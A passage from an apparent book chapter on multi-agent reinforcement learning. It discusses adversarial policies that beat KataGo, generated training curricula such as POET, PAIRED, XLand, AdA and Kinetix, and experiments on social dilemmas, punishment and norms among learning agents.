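Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the victims' losses. The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner. To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the adversary's position with a typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, the same change hurt the runner, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

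Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only on the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. One that trained on both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack, and new adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as before, this time by lying on the ground and tripping them. Retraining did bring some progress, since the adversary now had to interfere physically with the runner.

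These agents were poor athletes by human standards, so perhaps they were easy to beat because they had not trained enough. Attacking a program that plays far better than people do would test this explanation.

### How AlphaZero-style training makes its own curriculum

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations, using both outputs to decide which to follow. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen by itself. The program plays complete games against itself this way, and training then shifts the move probabilities towards the search's choices and the estimates towards the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

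As with TD-Gammon, the opponent improves along with the program, but the curriculum is narrow. AlphaZero learns each type of game from scratch, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, lists transfer between games as an open question. Every training game also begins from the empty board, as *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out, so the program reaches only positions that its own play leads to. A 2023 method called Go-Exploit starts some games from stored positions instead. According to *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), the method's developers argue that always starting at the beginning can leave the program poorly trained on important positions deep in the game.

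### The adversary that beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained in the AlphaZero style. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in a July 2026 match, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with the handicap.

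*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Because it started with random weights, it would have lost every game against the full program. So the researchers trained it against early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

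Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, at a point where the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from making harmful passes and repeated the attack, which produced a more interesting adversary.

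In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary leaves a small group for KataGo to surround, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save it by capturing the small group inside, as any amateur would. Instead, it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the very last move. More search helps, but not enough:

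| Search steps KataGo makes per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million steps, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer and is far beyond any human player. The adversary itself is weak. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice Go player on the team, beat it convincingly. The result is a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top suggests that such circles should become rare near the highest level of skill, but this one includes a player near the top and one near the bottom.

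One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Other Go programs share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, superhuman programs it had never trained against, and people have since beaten several more with the same trick.

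### Why self-play misses these positions

Suppose a network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe. In self-play, both players use that network, so the attacker doesn't attack the ring and the defender never loses it. Training therefore doesn't correct the mistake, even as both players get stronger. Tesauro warned about this kind of "self-consistent" error.

Playing many games doesn't solve the problem. KataGo's public training run has produced more than 95 million, but a kind of position that comes up once in ten million games would have appeared in only about ten of them.

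*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports another example, called the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones when it should not, then can't capture one back because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. According to a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, but the rule almost never matters there, so the gift is harmless. KataGo seems to have learned a habit that is right in nearly every game it plays against itself.

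The design of the network was another possible cause. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. An adversary still used a ring to beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though a general weakness of deep learning could also explain the result.

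### Can more competition fix it?

A defender of the thesis can reply that an adversary is just another opponent. On this view, if it beats KataGo, then KataGo's curriculum was too short or its opponents were too alike, and more competition would fix the problem.

KataGo's developer tried a simple version of this fix. The program began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions with rings in December 2022, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

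Tseng and colleagues went further and ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, then the adversary trained until it could beat KataGo again or ran out of computing power. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The table shows how adversaries did against the defended programs.

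| Defended program | KataGo's search steps | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race, final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |

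The reply is partly right. KataGo could learn something from each new adversary, and its final version could still beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, so its old weaknesses had not returned as it fixed new ones. New attacks also became harder to find. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps.

But the nine rounds did not teach KataGo to defend against attacks on rings in general. All the adversaries attacked rings, varying only details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. To a human these are the same trick with the same easy answer, but KataGo apparently learned to handle each version separately, even with many examples to learn from. This suggests that positions missing from the training data are only part of the explanation, and that the network also generalises badly from the ones it trains on. The arms race weakened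 KataGo's ordinary play somewhat too, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the version it started from.

A perfect defence may be unrealistic, since nobody expects perfect play in Go. Tseng and colleagues also use a more modest standard they call human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can answer these attacks almost every time.

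Nine rounds may also be too few. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect KataGo completely, and that training a varied population of players might find such attacks automatically. The main obstacle is computing power, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much of it as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a possible shortcut called MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent fails and doesn't require training an adversary. If that works well enough, it would weaken the case for competition.

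Adversaries are also harder to use when a game is not zero-sum. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a plain adversary learned to ruin the game for both players by collecting no coins, which reveals nothing about the victim's weaknesses. Adversaries that also had to act in their own interest found real weaknesses, and training against them made agents more robust.

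KataGo has kept training since these tests, with strong new networks announced on its site in March and April 2026. The site's ratings can't show whether those networks still lose to rings, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks.

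## Generated worlds: harder tasks without a rival player

Self-play left KataGo unprepared for positions that its own games almost never reached. An algorithm can also generate tasks for a learner. Training on these tasks without a rival tests the thesis's fifth claim, that competition is necessary.

### Terrains that get harder as walkers improve

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) object that self-play changes only the opponent and leaves the rest of the environment fixed. They argue that no amount of practice against Go opponents will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. Their algorithm, POET, changes the environment instead.

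The learner is a simulated two-legged walker with motors in its hips and knees. It scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. POET starts with one walker on flat ground and keeps repeating three steps:

1. **Make new terrains.** POET randomly changes the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness of terrains where a walker already scores at least 200. It keeps a new terrain only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which excludes terrains that are too hard or too easy, and it prefers terrains unlike earlier ones.
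2. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own terrain.
3. **Transfer.** POET tries walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one POET run, a walker got better at crossing flat ground after training on harder terrain. It had first learned to shuffle along the flat ground in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to terrain with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this copy back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

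Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on three of the difficult terrains that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because this avoided the penalty for falling.

A fairer comparison gave new walkers a curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles to the level of the target terrain. With as much training as POET had used, these walkers often solved targets in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two. POET solved no terrain in the hardest class when the researchers switched off transfers between terrains. Useful preparation for a terrain often came from practice on a different kind of terrain, which a curriculum aimed directly at the target would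 miss.

All the targets were terrains that POET had already solved. This favours POET, which can't guarantee to solve a terrain chosen in advance. The experiment still shows that learners can work through a long series of harder tasks without an opponent. Walkers do compete for places on terrains, but nobody tries to stop a walker from reaching the end.

POET cannot progress indefinitely, because the designers chose the types of obstacle and set a maximum for each. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents a later version, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

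### Regret as a reward for the task-setter

POET generates many terrains and discards most of them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a task-setter, a network that learns to build mazes for a learner. Choosing the task-setter's reward is difficult, because if it is rewarded whenever the learner fails, it can simply wall off the goal.

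Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze separately. The task-setter's reward is the regret, which is the second agent's score minus the learner's:

regret = *U*(second agent) − *U*(learner).

Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, minus 0.01 for each step taken, and that failing earns 0.

| Maze | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 5 steps away | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
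| One wall to go around, 10 steps | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Winding corridor, 40 steps | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task-setter rewarded only for the learner's failure would value the last three mazes equally. If the reward is regret instead, the task-setter gets nothing for the impossible maze, because the second agent fails too. The best maze for the task-setter is the easiest one that the second agent solves and the learner does not. Once the learner gets around the wall as quickly as the second agent, the regret for that maze drops to zero, and the winding corridor becomes the most rewarding. In practice, both agents make several attempts, and the algorithm subtracts the learner's average score from the second agent's best.

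This makes the second agent's ability important, because the task-setter gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve, whether the maze is impossible or just too hard for them so far.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes they had never seen. The table gives success rates over 50 trials, ten for each of five trained agents.

| How training mazes were chosen | Labyrinth | Maze |
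|---|---|---|
| To maximise regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| To minimise the learner's score | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED still involves a contest, a zero-sum game between the learner and a side made up of the task-setter and a second agent. That side's shared reward is the regret, and the learner's reward is the negative of it. Dennis and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium where the task-setter and second agent jointly play a best response, the learner's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training may never reach such an equilibrium.

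Within the maze, though, the learner has no opponent to chase it or block its way. PAIRED shows that an agent can learn from generated tasks this way, but it does not show that training can do without competition altogether, because the task-setter still competes with the learner. A task-setter that minimised the learners' score also competed with them, and those learners did much worse. Competition was useful only when the reward directed the task-setter towards tasks the learner could hope to solve.

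### XLand: many games in many worlds

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) combined generated tasks with other players. Its environment, DeepMind's XLand, is a simulated 3D space with ramps, raised floors and movable objects. An agent sees the space in the first person and receives a description of its own goal, but not of anyone else's. Its goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to be near a yellow one while an opponent is in view. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns 1 point for each step at which its goal is satisfied.

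A task combines a world, a goal for each player, and policies for the other players. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles alone have more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible layouts, and the goals can form more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. The agent trained on about 700,000 games.

Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by taking the situations in which at least one player earns a reward and finding the fraction in which another player does not. Hide-and-seek scores 1, because the hider and the seeker never earn a reward together. A game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. XLand covers the whole range, and also includes games in which players can pursue their goals independently.

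The training system continually proposed random tasks. The agent and a control policy that acted at random each attempted every proposed task ten times. The system accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the control, and the control did badly. Under one possible setting, the agent had to beat the control by more than 2 points in every attempt and never score above 450. Several agents trained at once with different thresholds, and the system copied and varied the settings of those that did best. When Stooke and colleagues removed the task selection, the agents' score at the tenth percentile of test tasks, which reflects how they do on tasks they find hard, fell by about 65%.

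Training ran for five generations of agents. In the first two, an agent earned a reward for satisfying a goal and then another for undoing it, which encouraged it to explore. The best agent of each generation became a possible opponent or partner for the next.

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 world-game pairs with seven policies for the other players. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. This breadth is impressive, but the standard of skill is low, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to meet it.

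Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on hide-and-seek, which was not among its training tasks. They took 13 copies of the agent from successive points in the last generation's training and had every pair play in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained against the others. Some of the training games involved keeping another player in view, so the test combined familiar elements in a new way. The improvement is still real transfer, because it came from practice on other games.

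Stooke and colleagues also gave the final agent another 100 million steps of training, about half an hour, on each of several hand-designed tasks. Its average score rose from 39% of the theoretical maximum to 77%. An agent trained from scratch for the same 100 million steps reached 9%. This is a far larger advantage than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had on their five new tasks, though the XLand tasks were closer to what the agent had practised. The comparison doesn't count the final agent's original training.

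The agent's failures often reflected what its training worlds had lacked. None of them had contained an inescapable pit, so when the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm, it fell in and got stuck. It once turned a slab into a ramp, but failed when it had to build several ramps. In another task, the other player followed the agent, which had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent failed at first, but learned an easy version with the extra half hour of training.

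As training went on, the system increasingly selected more competitive games and stronger opponents, so rivals probably supplied some of the useful difficulty. But Stooke and colleagues kept a varied pool of other players in their ablations, so these tests can't separate the effect of rivals from that of varied worlds and goals.

### AdA: general skill without rivals

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, comes closer to separating them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained one version only on single-player tasks and another on a mixture of these and tasks in which two players shared a goal. Neither version had to compete for its reward.

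AdA's worlds added rules by which objects turn into other objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent sometimes had to discover these rules by experiment. It had several tries at each task and remembered what happened in earlier tries, although its network's weights did not change after training.

The team compared the single-player version of AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not practised. Both improved with repeated tries, and AdA's scores rose at least as fast as the human players' on most tasks. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported a lag in the controls. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such tasks were extremely rare in its training.

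The team also tested what AdA's generality depended on. AdA did much worse when tasks were chosen at random from the pool than when the system kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret. The system estimated regret from a single agent's training data, such as the agent's prediction errors, so it didn't need a second agent like the one in PAIRED. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although the system did not select directly for complexity.

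With network size held constant, agents also scored higher on new tasks after training on a larger pool of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, giving 200 million tasks, and the larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, giving 25 billion. The larger network gained more from the larger pool than the smaller network did.

This is strong evidence that a variety of well-chosen tasks can produce general skill without rivals. The team still suggests that settings with several agents may be important for larger systems, because the complexity of those settings has no fixed limit. They base this on an experiment that found simple worlds can limit what a larger network gains. That result supports using more complex worlds, but it doesn't show that the complexity must come from other agents.

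### Kinetix and the choice of tasks

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generated tens of millions of solo tasks in a simpler world. Each task is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, which can form a walking robot, a grasping arm or a pinball table. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red.

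Most random scenes are trivial or impossible. The training system therefore runs the agent on a large batch of them and selects those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. This formula favours scenes that the agent solves about half the time, so it keeps training about as difficult as an evenly matched opponent would in self-play.

After training on random scenes, the agent could solve most of the small hand-designed levels it had never seen. It solved fewer of the medium ones, and its progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suggest that more complex random scenes are more likely to be impossible, which leaves the agent fewer useful scenes to learn from. Training the agent further on a particular level worked much better than training a new agent from scratch, and let it solve some levels that the new agent could not.

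In preliminary tests, two methods that had worked in other environments, one of them similar to AdA's archive, did no better than using random scenes. So the best rule for choosing tasks seems to depend on the world. The question is still open, and *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates practice problems for AI systems that invent learning algorithms, includes the design of training environments as one of its subjects. Its starting code selects levels the same way Kinetix does.

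Other methods choose rivals and worlds together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one, MAESTRO, which looks for the pair with the highest regret. Suppose a learner's regret in an open field is 0.5 against either of two rivals, while in a maze it is 0.8 against the first and 0.1 against the second. Average regret is higher in the field (0.5) than in the maze (0.45), and higher against the first rival than the second. Choosing each separately would therefore pair the first rival with the field, where regret is 0.5, and miss the 0.8 in the maze. Choosing the rival can add something that choosing the world alone does not, but how much it adds depends on the world.

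### How much does variety explain?

Variety seems to explain much of the generality that one might credit to rivalry. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents competed in only one game, and their skills barely helped them elsewhere. AdA trained on billions of tasks without a rival and adapted to many new ones. Variety also seems to help when rivals are present. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained by self-play on zero-sum games improve more on other reasoning tests when they play more families of games.

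The fifth claim therefore fails if it means that general skill requires competition. Rivals might still produce the same skill with less computing power. To find out, researchers would have to train agents with and without rivals in the same worlds, using the same network and amount of computing power. Comparing XLand's agent with AdA can't settle this, because AdA also had new rules, a different kind of network and a memory that lasted from one try to the next.

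Generated tasks do not support the claim of unlimited growth either. People chose POET's obstacles, XLand's goals and the shapes in Kinetix, and the agents' failures show how much those choices matter. With a task-setter, researchers don't have to design each task, but they still have to design the space of possible tasks. Adding a rival to that space gives the learner more situations to handle, but no new kinds of object or goal.

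## Social dilemmas as a source of new challenges

While a task-setter or a rival leaves the rules of the learner's game unchanged, groups of people change their own rules, often to stop members from taking advantage of one another. This is the cooperative half of Leibo and colleagues' argument, in which each new rule can create a new problem.

Confessing is always the best choice for each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a dilemma of that kind can start a sequence of challenges only if the players can change the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues call a system of rules, norms or beliefs that does this an "institution". An institution has to change the behaviour of enough of the group, because one herder who uses less of a shared pasture can't save it if everyone else carries on as before.

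### Who watches the watchman?

Suppose four players each hold 10 coins and can put them into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes 10 coins gets 5 of them back, and so ends up 5 coins worse off than by keeping them, whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 20 coins if everyone contributes, and only 10 if nobody does.

A fine of 6 for keeping your coins solves this problem, because paying 6 is worse than losing 5. But someone has to keep watch. Suppose three players always contribute, the fourth contributes only if somebody is watching, and keeping watch costs 6.

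| | Watchman | Other two contributors, each | Fourth player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | 15 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| One player watches | 14 | 20 | 20 | 74 |

Securing the contribution costs the watchman 6 coins and brings him 5. The group as a whole gains 4, and the other two contributors gain 5 each without keeping watch, so everyone wants someone else to do it. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which people benefit from enforcement but leave the work to others.

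The group could pay the watchman through a levy of 2 coins from each of the other three, which would cover his costs and leave him with 20 coins and the others with 18 each. But he would keep watch for any payment above 1 coin, so each of the others can refuse to pay and hope that somebody else does. The group then needs someone to enforce the levy, and that person will also want to be paid.

Leibo and colleagues write that solving one social dilemma makes another appear elsewhere, which they call the "no-free lunch" property of social dilemmas. They suggest that this may produce a sequence of challenges that grow steadily in scope and complexity. They also cite evidence that stateless societies have norms against second-order free riding, which suggests that people have faced this problem for a long time.

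The example shows how the problem can recur, but not that it grows. The first dilemma was about contributing 10 coins, the second about spending 6 and the third about paying 2. After paying for the watch, the group has gained only 4 coins, so enforcing the levy isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. If the stakes are fixed and every new institution costs at least some minimum amount, the costs must eventually use up the gains from cooperation. The sequence can continue only if cooperation becomes more valuable or enforcement becomes cheaper.

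Leibo and colleagues describe one way this might have happened in human evolution. As groups grew, rule-breakers had more opportunities. Small-scale societies often executed violent members, which over many generations made people less aggressive and more tolerant of those outside their family. Greater tolerance may have helped language develop, and language made it easier to coordinate punishment and spread word of who deserved it. They think institutions might keep accumulating through this loop indefinitely, but this is a hypothesis about the distant past, and they have no experiment that reproduces it.

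### Could the chain end early?

Other researchers have proposed ways to escape the second-order problem. One proposal is that punishing may cost much less than cooperating. In the example, if keeping watch cost 4 coins instead of 6, a player would gain 1 by doing it, so somebody would watch if nobody else did. Leibo and colleagues accept that monitoring is sometimes cheap, as it is for farmland use, but point out that it is expensive for many shared resources.

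Many people could also punish together, so that the burden on each is small, but coordination adds its own burden. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources well, and several of them use complex and fairly demanding arrangements to make punishment effective and legitimate.

A third proposal relies on reputation. Someone who doesn't contribute to one task could lose other people's help with the next. But the group then needs a way to assign and communicate reputations, and people can cheat by inflating their own.

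These replies show that each solution has a drawback or gives cheats a new opportunity, but not that the remaining problem is always serious. Leibo and colleagues concede that the proposals may explain some real cooperation. They also list as open questions whether the no-free-lunch property can be formalised and which experiments could support or refute it, so it is best treated as a conjecture.

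### Apples on a commons

Most of the relevant experiments use sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating means carrying out a whole policy over many steps instead of making a single choice. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define them for any number of players. If ℓ of the other players cooperate, a player earns *R*<sub>c</sub>(ℓ + 1) on average by cooperating and *R*<sub>d</sub>(ℓ) by defecting. Each player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than by cooperating while all the others defect. There must also be a temptation to defect when few others cooperate ("fear"), when most others do ("greed"), or both. In the four-player coin game, cooperating earns 5(ℓ + 1) and defecting earns 10 + 5ℓ. Defecting always earns 5 more, so both temptations are present.

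In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents collect apples on a grid. At each step, an apple's chance of growing back is 10% if more than four others remain nearby, 1% if only one or two remain, and zero if none does. If the agents strip an area bare, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps. Firing it brings no direct reward or penalty, but takes time the agent could have spent collecting apples.

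An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

- **Naivety:** for about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents got better at finding them and stopped using the beam, which did nothing for them.
- **Tragedy:** the agents became so good at harvesting that they ran out of apples about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random.
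- **Maturity:** from about episode 1,500, the agents learned to keep scarce apples for themselves by removing one another. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The agents created this sequence of challenges themselves. As they got better at harvesting, apples became scarce, which made the beam useful. Their rewards fell as their skill improved, which again shows that reward can be a poor measure of progress.

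The apples had time to grow back because the agents used the beam so often that fewer of them were harvesting at any moment, not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, it drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while the others exhausted the apples on most of the map. Rewards were less equal on maps where walls made territories easier to defend.

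The beam also created a second dilemma. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by using it whatever the others did, yet the group did best when seven players did not use it. This is good evidence for one step of the no-free-lunch conjecture, because the solution to overharvesting had created a new conflict between individual and group. But Perolat and colleagues report no later phase in which the agents solved that conflict.

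### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues tried to make agents cooperate by giving them a dislike of inequality. In a group of *N* players, player *i* with reward *r*<sub>i</sub> has the utility

*U*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − (α/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>, 0) − (β/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>, 0),

where both sums run over the other players *j*. The first sum represents envy of players who have more, and the second represents guilt towards players who have less. The results were strongest with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent in a group of five has 8 apples and the rest have 4 each. Envy takes 5 points from each of the poorer agents, which leaves them at −1, while guilt takes only 0.2 from the richer one. Because players collect apples at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards count for less.

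Groups of five agents played two games. Harvest is a version of the apple commons. In Cleanup, waste collects in a river, and apples stop growing if too much builds up. An agent cleaning the river can't gather apples, so each agent does better if another does the cleaning. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another 50. Agents with ordinary selfish rewards failed to cooperate well in either game.

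In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it learned to fine those who took too much. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, but in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river. Both motives stopped working when the researchers delayed them, so their main effect may have been to give agents an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise become apparent only much later.

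The agents learned whom to fine and when, but the designers supplied both the fine and the envy that made agents willing to use it without outside reward. Leibo and colleagues are therefore only partly right to cite the fining as an early sign of an institution that emerged without design.

Envy does not solve the second-order problem in general, and it would make the problem worse for the watchman with the coins. If he does nothing, he is 10 coins behind one player, and envy lowers his reward by about 16.7 points. If he keeps watch, he is 6 coins behind each of the other three, and envy lowers it by 30. Envy did solve the problem in Harvest, but the group lost a large share of its reward to fines. Guilt avoided that loss, but agents that felt guilt were easy to exploit, so it worked only if most of the group felt it.

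### Growing populations

Selfish agents can also face new challenges because their numbers change. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) divided 960 agents into species, with one shared network per species, and spread them over a set of islands. If a species earned more reward on one island, more of its members went there in later episodes. The total number of agents stayed fixed, so growth on one island meant decline on others.

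In one game, each agent is a young clam that swims until it chooses to settle, then feeds in one place until the episode ends. Settling a step earlier gives one more step of feeding, so a clam on its own learns to settle immediately and never discovers the rich feeding grounds more than ten steps away. But on a crowded island, clams that settle next to each other get no food, so they spread out, and some reach the rich grounds.

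The researchers then tested members of the species alone. Those from growing populations swam straight to the rich grounds, while agents that had trained alone did not, even with an added reward for curiosity. Most of the growing populations levelled off at about 32 clams on the best islands. Agents that trained in a constant population of 32 also found the rich grounds, but less reliably, and later forgot them.

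This is a good example of exploration by exploitation, but the pressure comes from competition for space. Once the population settled at 32, its growth could no longer create new challenges.

A second game comes closer to a dilemma within a group. Agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth, and they earn more by eating the same type repeatedly. An agent that eats only one type therefore helps those that eat the other. In one version, the common shrub is worth at most 8 points and the rare one up to 250. Each agent could earn more by specialising in the rare shrub, but both kinds of specialist earn more when the other is present.

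Four species earned more in this game than a single species did. They divided labour usefully without any punishment, although the designers had made this easier by giving the species separate networks. The division of labour solved one dilemma, but the paper does not report that it led to another.

### Learning what to punish

People usually rely on norms to decide what deserves punishment. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which agents were given such a norm and learned to enforce it. Eight agents at a time collected berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and an agent that ate it began to earn only 1 point per berry a hundred steps later. The delay made it hard to discover which colour was poisonous. Agents could also fire a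 beam that took 20 points from the agent using it and 35 from the agent it hit.

In one version of the game, eating a poisonous berry made an agent appear in a different colour to the others, and whoever then hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Another version added a "silly" rule that marked agents the same way for eating harmless berries of one colour. A third version had no rules.

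The agents never learned to avoid the poison when there were no rules. With rules, they first stopped firing at innocent players, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents aren't punished for breaking a rule until others can enforce it, so better enforcement gave them a new reason to learn to follow it.

The silly rule made the agents avoid poison more reliably and kept them from returning to indiscriminate punishment, perhaps because it gave them more practice at enforcing rules. It raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training. The group loses 20 points overall each time an agent punishes a marked one.

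The game itself set the rules, marked offenders and gave players 15 points for punishing a marked player. Nobody had a reason to leave punishment to others, so the second-order problem could not arise.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents worked out for themselves what to punish. Each agent had a classifier, a network that learned from a public record of all punishments to predict which behaviour the group would punish. The agent received a bonus for punishing behaviour that fit this prediction, and usually a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

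In one of their two games, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster as its share of the berries rose, so everyone gained if the whole group planted the same one. Half the agents earned double for eating red and the other half for eating green, but every agent did better by eating than by planting. Agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted and turned grey after eating, which made free riders easy to spot.

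Agents with classifiers agreed on a colour more often than agents without them, and earned more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. But chance habits from early in training became norms, so some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

The norms were also fragile. The researchers normally froze the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the second game, which was about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell again. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest, but couldn't confirm, that agents may forget how to punish a behaviour once it has disappeared, which would allow it to return. If they are right, a norm's success can lead to its collapse, and the group repeats the same cycle, much as self-play agents do when they forget old opponents.

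Norms can also spread without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents and maintained them as the group's membership changed. The experiments concern how agents learn the rules and don't explain why a selfish agent would obey them.

### Cooperating with strangers

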